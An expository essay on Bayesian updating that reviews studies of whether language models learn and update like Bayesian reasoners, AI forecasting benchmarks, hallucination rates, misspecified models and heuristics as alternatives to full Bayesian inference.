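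Language models do much of their learning by predicting text under a log score, for which the best possible predictor is Bayesian. Knowing what kind of text it is helps in predicting it. Suppose the training text contains lists of countries with their capitals and lists of countries with their largest cities. Lists of capitals are four times as common, but their writers mistakenly give the largest city 5% of the time. A new list pairs Brazil with São Paulo, then Turkey with Istanbul, and the third country is Australia. The table shows the ideal prediction after seeing neither, one or both of the first two entries.

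| Entries read so far | Credence that the list is of largest cities | Probability of "Sydney" for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Brazil | 83% | 84% |
| Brazil and Turkey | 99% | 99% |

A network that learned to make these predictions would seem to pick up the rule from two examples, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it happens when a model infers a concept that the examples in its prompt share. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference.

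Xie and colleagues argued that models acquire this ability because real documents stay on one subject for long stretches, so inferring the subject early helps predict the rest. They built a small artificial data set with this property and trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older LSTMs on it. Both learned in context, and larger networks did so better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The order of the examples also affected the results, and some networks did better with no examples than with a few. That could happen if a row of examples looks so unlike ordinary text that it points to the wrong source.

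The survey describes a 2024 analysis of how quickly such inference should go, in which the error per example is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources and τ is the length of the prompt. The same formula follows from the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor. If N sources are equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian mixture's total extra log loss is at most log N, which averages to log(N)/τ over τ examples. With a million possible sources, the bound is about 20 bits in total, or 0.2 bits per example over 100 examples. This explains why a good predictor would learn from a prompt, but experiments are needed to show whether actual models update this way.

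### Comparing the next toss with later ones

As with the doctor's second test, a coherent reasoner's expected future credence equals its present credence. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For example, suppose a coin lands heads three times, and every bias was considered equally likely before the first toss. Before the fourth toss, the reasoner's credence in heads is 0.8 for that toss and for every later one.

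Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test. They gave a model a series of results, such as 50 coin tosses, and had it generate further tosses one at a time. They repeated this many times and checked whether the later tosses came up heads as often, on average, as the first, and whether each generated toss was as closely related to distant tosses as to the next one. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an exact Bayesian model and calculated the range that would contain 95% of its results.

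Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50 and to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the generated results change the model's predictions on average, the model is treating its own output as new evidence, which the paper calls "introspective hallucinations".

They tested six models that were already in use by 2023, from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4, on three kinds of data.

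- Coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. When the models added 25 tosses to the 50, most results were within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4's were outside it for two of the coins. When they added 100 tosses, more models failed.
- Numbers from a bell curve. With 100 numbers observed and 50 generated, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- Short descriptions of patients, in which 70% of those with a symptom had a disease and 30% of those without it did. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these, and both deviated from the Bayesian range.

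Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias fell as they saw more tosses. With four times as many tosses, the spread of a Bayesian's credences should roughly halve. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which is true if "Bayesian" means following Bayes' rule exactly. They acknowledge that small errors add up over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each coin toss, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100.

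The test also assumes that the 51st and 75th tosses should have the same probability of heads. It has to compare different tosses because a model that generates tosses one at a time can't fail a similar test about a single toss. Its probability of heads on the 75th toss, given the first 50, is the average of its predictions over all the ways it might generate tosses 51 to 74. The assumption is right for a coin, but most text changes as it goes on, and a Bayesian who suspected that the source was changing could also fail the test. The failures therefore show that the models did not treat the data as coming from one fixed source, though after 50 or 100 results they probably should have.

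### Biased starting points

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used biased coins but reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that models often start with a biased prior but then broadly follow Bayes' rule, and that most of the deviations came from the priors.

A bad prior matters less as evidence comes in. Suppose a model starts as if it had already seen eight heads and two tails, so it first predicts 80% heads. After 100 tosses with 25 heads, it should predict 33/110, or 30%. A reasoner who started with no preference would predict 26/102, or 25%. The gap between their predictions has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 5.

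Gupta and colleagues also found that the tosses in a prompt outweighed statements about the coin's bias. An ideal reasoner would often do the same, so this is not necessarily a failure to follow instructions. Suppose the prompt says the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and 5 of the next 20 tosses are heads. These tosses are about 286,000 times more probable if every bias is equally likely than if the description is true. Even a reasoner who was 99% sure of the description before the tosses should be almost certain afterward that it is false.

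### Coins, films and patients

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted Edwards's experiment to conversations in which evidence arrives one piece at a time. It tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024 and are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 tosses of a coin with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads, and after each toss it predicted the next.

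The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, much as people do, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A biased prior doesn't explain this well, because 100 tosses should have outweighed it.

The wording of the question may explain some of it. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to "predict the next flip", offered heads and tails as options, and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's credence. But the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 25% of the time is always tails. A model that had learned to give the best answer would put nearly all its probability on "tails", even if it had calculated the 25% correctly. Larger models may be better at giving the best answer.

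Models, especially smaller ones, could also make different predictions from the same tosses depending on whether the tosses arrived one by one or all at once. Because a model may favour an option for its position in the list, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. Even a good average can hide incoherent individual answers, since an ideal reasoner's credences would not depend on the order of the options.

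In another task, a model saw 50 film ratings from a person who belonged to one of four types, and predicted that person's rating of another film. The films had no titles, so the model had to rely on the pattern of ratings. Larger models were better at identifying the type but did not reliably make better predictions as a result. Their predictions sometimes improved when the researchers told them to assume the person belonged to the type they had just judged most likely.

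A coherent reasoner would gain little from this. If it is 80% sure that someone belongs to a type that would give the film 4.5 stars on average, and 20% sure of a type that would give it 2, it must predict 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4 stars. Samanta and colleagues also tried averaging over the types this way, and the results were largely the same as when the model assumed the most likely type. The models' direct predictions therefore seem not to have used everything the models could infer about the person.

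The remaining tasks tested whether a model can adjust for how people describe things. Simulated patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms, and the model judged how urgent each case was. Larger models recognised the patients' styles more reliably, but tended to overestimate or underestimate the urgency of moderate cases. They also did worse when they talked with the patient than when they only read the same evidence. In a similar task about social conflicts from Reddit, models that talked with the person telling the story were biased in that person's favour.

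Most of these results come from the probabilities a model assigns when it answers immediately. A model that can write out a calculation or run a program can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly. These experiments therefore mostly show how models update without working through a problem, and give little evidence of how well the strongest current models can update when they do.

### Looking for a posterior inside the model

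A single prediction can't show whether a model has a posterior, because how much a prediction should change with new evidence depends on the evidence already behind it. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the right prediction for heads is 50% both before any tosses and after 50 heads in 100 tosses. One more head should raise the first prediction to 67% but the second only to 50.5%.

If a model passes Falck and colleagues' test, a posterior can be extracted from its predictions alone. The model generates a very long series of tosses, and the proportion of heads gives one possible value for the coin's bias. Many such runs give a distribution over the bias, which is the posterior. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that if a model gives the same probability to any series of tosses whatever their order, its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian with some prior over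 the coin's bias.

This shows only that the model behaves as if it had a posterior. Researchers have to examine the network's internal states to find out whether any of them represent one. Mikulik and colleagues did this for tasks with coins and slot machines, where they knew the ideal solution. In a language model, the possible sources include every author, subject and style, and nobody can write down the ideal state for comparison. Studying how a large model handles an artificial task is easier, but success there would not show that the model handles ordinary text the same way.

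### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha and others tried to improve models' updating directly. In their main task, a model recommended flights to a simulated user over several rounds. After each round it was shown which flight the user preferred, so it could gradually learn how much the user cared about features such as price or the number of stops. Without special training, models improved little after the first round, while an exact Bayesian program kept improving.

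The researchers then trained models on conversations between users and the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training on conversations with an assistant that was given the user's preferences at the start and was always right. One likely reason is that the Bayesian program's choices depend only on evidence that the model is also given. Suppose the user's earlier choices make it 60% likely that they will pick the morning flight. The assistant with the user's preferences would recommend another flight in 40% of such cases, and the earlier choices don't show which cases those are. The Bayesian program would recommend the morning flight every time, so the model needs fewer examples to learn how to base recommendations on earlier choices.

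The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and products in an online shop, which the training had not included. This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than facts about flights. But the new tasks had much the same structure, since each involved inferring a person's tastes from a few choices. The training also rewarded correct recommendations rather than accurate credences, so a model could learn to recommend the morning flight whenever it is the most likely choice without distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

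### Forecasting real events

Forecasting real events tests the ability to find evidence, choose a prior and update, all at once. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The model's score was worse by 0.020, which is the penalty added by credences 14 percentage points away from the right ones.

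By July 2026, the best systems had likely closed the gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant and combines forecasts from several models. Much of its success may therefore come from gathering evidence and averaging out errors rather than from how any single model updates.

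A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similar result. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average scores relative to the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
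| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus competition that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August.

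Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human scores come from 2024, so comparing them with 2026 systems depends on a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

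A more serious objection concerns questions from prediction markets, for which ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters with that price in *The Copier Line*. By August, 442 had done worse than if they had copied it, and none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. An ideal reasoner would use the price too, since it is part of the available evidence. But when two forecasters both start from a good market price, their similar scores are weak evidence of how well either would do without it.

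Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how far this extends to other kinds. One kind is conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. These are the closest to Bayes' rule, because a reasoner who follows the rule and learns that the Democrats won will adopt exactly the credence in a crash that it already had conditional on their winning. They are also hard to score, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good.

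### Answering without knowing

Forecasters have to give a probability, but in ordinary use a model usually just gives an answer. The only sign of its confidence is then whether it responds with an answer or with "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy.

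Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. A model that never gave a wrong answer would have a rate of 0%, and one that always answered, and was never partly right, would have a rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answers more of the questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

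The firm also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It doesn't list the proportion correct for Claude Opus 5.5, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 or any figures in the last column of the table, so these are calculated using the net scores.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Chance that a full answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
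| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 87% |

A model with accurate credences can still have a high hallucination rate. Answering a question raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a reasoner with perfectly accurate credences is 90% sure of its answers to 80 questions and 10% sure of its answers to 20 others. It should answer only the 80, and would get 72 right and 8 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 8/28, or 29%. If it answered the other 20 as well, it would get 2 more right and 18 more wrong, and its net score would fall from 64 to 48.

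The reliability of a plain answer depends on which model gives it. A plain answer from Claude Opus 5.5 is wrong about one time in five, and one from Gemini 4 Argon about one time in 25. Reliability can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's plain answers were wrong 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although its training had given it the same facts in both cases. To find out whether a model's credences follow its evidence, researchers would have to ask it for a probability with each answer and check, for example, whether the answers it calls 70% likely are right 70% of the time.

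## When using less evidence gives better judgement

In the poker-chip experiments, people who gave the evidence too little weight made a mistake, because they knew exactly how the experimenter had drawn the chips. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know how their evidence came about. If they assume wrongly, they can judge better by ignoring some of the evidence, even when it is true and takes no effort to get.

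### Ten copies of one report

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper reports that it is true. The newspaper would do so with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the credence rises to 80%. Nine other newspapers then copy the report. They would have copied it whether or not the claim was true, so the right credence is still 80%. A reader who treats all ten reports as independent multiplies the odds by 4 ten times and gets odds of about a million to one.

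The table shows the expected scores of three readers, given that the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Lower scores are better.

| Reports used | Credence | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.25 |
| One | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.16 |
| Ten, as if independent | 99.9999% | 4.00 bits | 0.20 |

Using only one of the ten newspaper reports is the best policy on both scores. On the log score, using none of them is better than counting all ten.

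Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, doesn't hold for someone whose likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true, and a bet on it wins 1 unit if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. Someone who counts one report turns the bet down, while someone who counts ten expects to gain almost 1 unit. The bet's true expected value is 0.8 − 20, or −19.2 units.

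An ideal reasoner would read all ten papers and still arrive at 80%, because it would know that they were copies. Even if a reader thinks there is only a 1% chance that the papers are copies rather than independent, the ten reports give odds of about 57 to 1, instead of the million to 1 that the overconfident reader reached by ignoring that possibility. If the claim were true, ten independent papers would all be right only 11% of the time, whereas copies always agree, so the agreement is evidence of copying.

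### When no hypothesis is true

That reader's model was misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses was true. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that scientists can rarely expect to avoid this. Climate scientists, for example, often point out that all current climate models are false.

As evidence comes in, the posterior usually gathers on whichever false hypothesis is closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time. With each toss, the logarithm of the odds in favour of 40% changes on average by

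½ log₂(0.4/0.7) + ½ log₂(0.6/0.3) = 0.096 bits.

Each toss favours 40% by 0.097 bits on average, the difference between the two hypotheses' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth (0.126 and 0.029 bits). After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 40% are typically about 800 to 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth (*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*).

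The closest hypothesis can still be wrong about something important. In an example from Shalizi's *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), the data come equally often from two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, each with a variance of 1. A reasoner who considers only single bell curves with a variance of 1 becomes certain that the mean is 0, which is true, and that the variance is 1, when it is 2. Values more than 3 away from 0 turn up about 2.3% of the time, eight times as often as this reasoner expects.

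*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when two or more false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can keep shifting between them however much data arrives. Suppose the coin is fair again, but the reasoner thinks it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10^17 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis over the other. The chance that the reasoner is more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses after that many tosses is about 91%.

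Before the first toss, this reasoner gave each hypothesis a credence of 50% and so predicted heads with probability 50%, which was exactly right. After 10,000 tosses it usually predicts 60% or 40%, so the evidence has made its predictions worse.

Allowing more hypotheses doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Autzen describes a reasoner who considers every possible bias towards heads or tails, but not the possibility that the coin is perfectly fair. If the coin is fair, then after many tosses the reasoner's credence that it favours heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 20% chance of being more than 90% sure of a false answer. The reasoner's credences about the size of the bias would reveal the mistake, because they concentrate near zero. Shalizi notes that a sensible statistician would compare the model's predictions with the data and see that they didn't match,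 but Bayes' rule doesn't include such a check.

### Giving the data less weight

In these examples, the reasoner's hypotheses did not include the right answer. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a case where the right curve is among the hypotheses and has a substantial prior, but Bayesian updating still favours other curves.

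They generated each pair of numbers, X and Y, by tossing a fair coin. If it landed heads, X was a random number between −1 and 1 and Y was random noise around 0; if it landed tails, both were exactly 0. In their model, Y is a polynomial in X of degree 50 or less, plus noise that is equally large everywhere. The model includes the right curve, the flat line Y = 0, so it is wrong only about the noise.

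After 100 points, the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly, and it moved to more and more complex curves as the number of points grew. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), about half of the data, the same method predicted very well, even though the removed points lie exactly on the right line.

This happens because a mixture of many wiggly curves can describe the data better than any single curve. Roughly, the curves agree near X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so the mixture's predictions are precise at 0 and spread out everywhere else, which fits the data. The mixture therefore gets a good log score, but the average of the curves is a poor estimate of Y. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for someone who cares only about the log score.

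Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

credence in h ∝ (prior of h) × (likelihood of h)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the reasoner never learns. In the example, an η of about 0.4 worked well. SafeBayes, the method for choosing η, has four steps.

1. List several values of η to try.
2. For each value, go through the data in order, updating on each point with that η.
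3. Before each update, work out the log score that each hypothesis would get on the new point, and average these scores using the current credences as weights.
4. Choose the value of η with the lowest total.

Step 3 scores the hypotheses separately. A Bayesian would instead score the whole mixture's prediction, but this tends to pick an η close to 1, because the mixture's log score is good even when its estimates are bad.

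The formula has the same form as the rule for computation-limited updating, but here it discounts the evidence because the model may be wrong. It would also help the newspaper reader, since an η of 0.1 turns odds of 4^10 to 1 into the correct 4 to 1. An η of 0.4 would leave the odds at 256 to 1, so the right discount depends on how wrong the model is. People may underreact to evidence partly out of a habit that protects them when their sources overlap, although the poker-chip experiments can't show this.

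When the model was correct, SafeBayes performed almost as well as ordinary updating. This evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether the same problem occurs with real data.

### Deciding by one good reason

A reasoner can also use less evidence by not looking at some of it. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reject the idea that more information is always better, which they find in both Carnap and Good. They defend heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information.

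One example is take-the-best, a rule that can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a top-league football team.

1. Go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between two cities.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Judge the city that has it to be the larger one.

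In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with two methods that use every cue. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option. Multiple regression estimates a weight for each cue and accounts for how the cues vary together. The researchers used 20 data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices, and tested each method on cases it hadn't learned from.

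| Method | Correct on new cases | Cues looked up on average |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 2.4 |
| Tallying | 69% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression was the most accurate method only on the cases used to fit it. The differences on new cases are small, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

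Take-the-best also did well against more powerful methods, including a neural network and decision trees. In a 2003 study of city populations, it matched or beat them when they had learned from up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when they had learned from more. But the test included cities from the training set, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. Ordering the cues by a more careful measure that accounts for their overlap lowered its accuracy to about that of the other methods.

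Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much the method's answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that nobody can predict.

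For example, suppose every coin in a box lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and someone has to estimate the chance for one of them. Always answering 50% has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.01. Answering with the proportion of heads in n tosses has no bias, but its variance is 0.24/n, which is 0.048 after five tosses. With fewer than 24 tosses, ignoring them gives a smaller expected squared error than using that proportion.

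Take-the-best ignores overlap between cues, so it doesn't have to estimate that overlap from a small sample. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, this is most likely to help when observations are few or noisy. They also constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but performed worse than a version that allowed for overlap, because take-the-best had higher variance. In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, people who used heuristics also made more variable choices than people whose strategies were close to Bayesian.

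### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. They argue that regression does worse because it gives too much weight to a small sample, like someone who tosses a coin five times and takes the proportion of heads as the coin's probability of landing heads.

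With the coins, one can take a weighted average of 50% and the observed proportion. If B is the squared bias of always answering 50%, V is the variance of the proportion and w is the weight on the proportion, the squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²B.

This is lowest when w = B/(B + V), where it equals BV/(B + V), which is less than either B or V.

| Tosses | Error of answering 50% | Error of the proportion | Error of the best average | Best weight on the proportion |
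|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 17% |
| 24 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 81% |

The best average always beats both simpler answers, though after 100 tosses its lead over the proportion is too small to show in the table (0.0019 against 0.0024). Even five tosses are therefore worth using, provided they get only a little weight. A Bayesian who already expects coins to be close to fair gives them little weight automatically.

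Parpart and colleagues do the same for tallying. Under their prior, each cue points in a known direction and its weight is probably close to zero, with spread s. A large s gives a method close to ordinary regression. As s shrinks, the prior outweighs the data and all the estimated weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios affect which option is chosen, so in the limit the method becomes tallying, which counts every cue equally.

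Parpart and colleagues get take-the-best by using a prior that suppresses what the data suggest about overlap between cues. In the limit, as this prior becomes stronger, each cue's weight depends only on its validity. The prior by itself does not produce take-the-best, because they also have to assume a separate rule for deciding by the strongest cue alone.

Both kinds of prior were tested on the same 20 data sets. In every one, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best, whatever the size of the training sample. On house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100, which would be expected if its advantage came from relying less on small samples.

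Part of this success was guaranteed, since a range of priors with a heuristic at one end must contain something at least as good as the heuristic. More strikingly, the heuristic itself was never the best choice. But the researchers found the best prior strength by testing how well many of them predicted new cases, whereas a person with a new problem has to choose one beforehand. Someone who gave the proportion a weight of 81% after only five tosses would have a squared error of 0.032, three times that of someone who ignored the tosses.

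Showing that a heuristic matches Bayes' rule under some set of assumptions also proves little by itself. According to *Misspecified Bayesianism*, if there are finitely many hypotheses and none has a prior of zero, almost any credences are consistent with Bayes' rule under some wrong model of the evidence. The finding that certain priors predict well on real data is more informative. *Robust priors for regularized regression* builds on this by fitting a heuristic to the data and then pulling the regression's weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero.

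### Accuracy at the price of coherence

A heuristic can be accurate and still give answers that contradict one another. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that people often have to choose between making their judgements more accurate and making them more coherent.

Take-the-best can badly misjudge a city that does well on the most valid cue and poorly on all the others. One remedy is to check more cues before deciding. In the rule that Thorstad calls "take the n-best", a person keeps a running count of the cues that favour each city and stops when one city is ahead by n. With n = 1, this is take-the-best. Suppose n is 2, and three cities have these values on five cues, where a higher value suggests a larger city.

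| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- A against B: cue 1 is a tie, cue 2 favours B, and cues 3, 4 and 5 favour A. After five cues A is ahead by two, so the person judges A to be larger.
- B against C: cue 1 favours C, and cues 2, 3 and 4 favour B. After four cues B is ahead by two, so the person judges B to be larger.
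- C against A: cues 1 and 2 both favour C, so the person stops there and judges C to be larger.

These three judgements form a cycle, so they can't all be true. Take-the-best would have ranked the cities C, B, A, and adding up all five cues would have ranked them A, B, C, with totals of 6, 5 and 2. Both rankings are coherent. The contradiction arises because the person used different amounts of evidence for different pairs. Thorstad replies that considering all the evidence every time is often infeasible for bounded agents.

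The same thing can happen when people switch between strategies. Someone shopping for an aunt might think hard about which cereal she would prefer, rely on that answer for months, and then think hard again and reach the opposite conclusion, although nothing has changed since the week before. Applying a quick rule every week might avoid the inconsistency but give a worse answer.

This seems to conflict with De Bona and Staffel's result that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy. Thorstad answers that their result compares sets of credences, while the trade-off concerns the procedures that produce them. A procedure that never produces incoherent credences might be less accurate than one that sometimes does. People could use the more accurate procedure and repair its contradictions afterwards, but that also takes effort, since 20 cities form 1,140 groups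 of three to check.

Thorstad's examples show that the trade-off is possible, but not how common it is. Thorstad expects a higher n to improve accuracy, partly because a very high n turns the rule into tallying, which often does about as well as regression. But in the 20 data sets, take-the-best was slightly more accurate than tallying, so waiting for more cues may not help on average. If it does help, a bounded reasoner has a good reason to be less coherent than it could be.

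### The right target by another route

Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, points out that people have to choose between a heuristic and an ideal rule carried out badly, because they can't carry out the ideal rule perfectly. Karlan argues that the heuristic is often more accurate, and calls it a "local rational maximum", like the top of a hill that isn't the highest in the region. An ideal adviser who knew a person's limits and wanted them to be right would often recommend the heuristic, and might tell the newspaper reader to count any widely repeated story only once.

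On this view, heuristics approximate ideal reasoning in their results but not in their method. Karlan also stresses that their accuracy depends on the environment, whereas ideal rules work anywhere if someone applies them correctly. For example, people who recognise only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one. This works well for cities in the same country, but American participants did much worse when comparing cities in parts of the world they knew less about.

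A reader who counts all the stories as one report can also be wrong. If ten reporters investigated independently and agree, this reader stays at 80% when the odds should be a million to one. That mistake worsens the expected log score by only about 0.3 bits, compared with about 3.3 bits for treating ten copies as independent. A reader who can't tell whether the stories are independent therefore has good reason to count them as one, unless copying is rare.

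The ideal credence is still the right target in these cases. The reader who counts one report does well because an ideal reasoner would conclude 80% from all ten, and the best heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions suit the problems people use them on. But conditioning on more evidence does not always bring a bounded reasoner closer to the ideal. Bayes' rule works for the ideal reasoner because its hypotheses include the true one, and a bounded reasoner whose hypotheses are all false does not meet that condition.

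Outside invented examples, a bounded reasoner usually can't calculate the ideal credence to see which method comes closer to it. But it can test each method on new cases whose answers it later learns, which is what the researchers did with the 20 data sets.

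## Inferring what people want or know from how they behave

A reasoner can test its methods on new cases only if it later learns the right answers, and it often never learns what another person really wants or knows. Its evidence is what the person does and says. To update on that evidence, it needs a likelihood, the probability that the person would act as they did if they wanted or believed a certain thing.

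This likelihood comes from a behaviour model, which is a hypothesis about how a person's wants and beliefs produce what the person does or says. A shopper who takes the cheaper of two wines may be saving money, may like it better, or may not have noticed the other bottle. The choice supports one explanation over another only if it was more probable under the first.

### Noisy choice

If people always chose what they liked best, one choice would settle which of two things they preferred, and a single slip would make their behaviour impossible to explain. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common version, known as noisy choice or Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing option x is

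P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / Σ_y e^(βU(y)),

where U is utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake. Only β multiplied by utility affects the choices, so a careful person with a mild preference behaves exactly like a careless person with a strong one.

Suppose someone prefers either A or B by one unit of utility, and β is 1. They then pick their favourite 73% of the time, and each choice of B multiplies the odds that they prefer B by e, or about 2.7. An observer who starts at 50% and sees them pick B five times should end with odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, that they prefer B, which is a credence of about 99%.

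Now suppose the observer starts with 20% credence that the person has a habit of picking B, whichever option they prefer. After five choices of B, the observer's credence that the person prefers B is only about 65%.

| Times B chosen in a row | Credence that B is preferred, if habit is ruled out | Credence that B is preferred, with a 20% prior for habit | Credence in the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
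| 1 | 73% | 65% | 33% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 65% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 92% |

From the third choice onwards, each further B in an unbroken run makes the observer less sure that the person prefers B. A noisy chooser would probably have picked A at some point, so the run suggests a habit, which is no evidence of what the person wants. Someone who picks B four times and A once doesn't have this habit, so the observer's credence that they prefer B is 95%.

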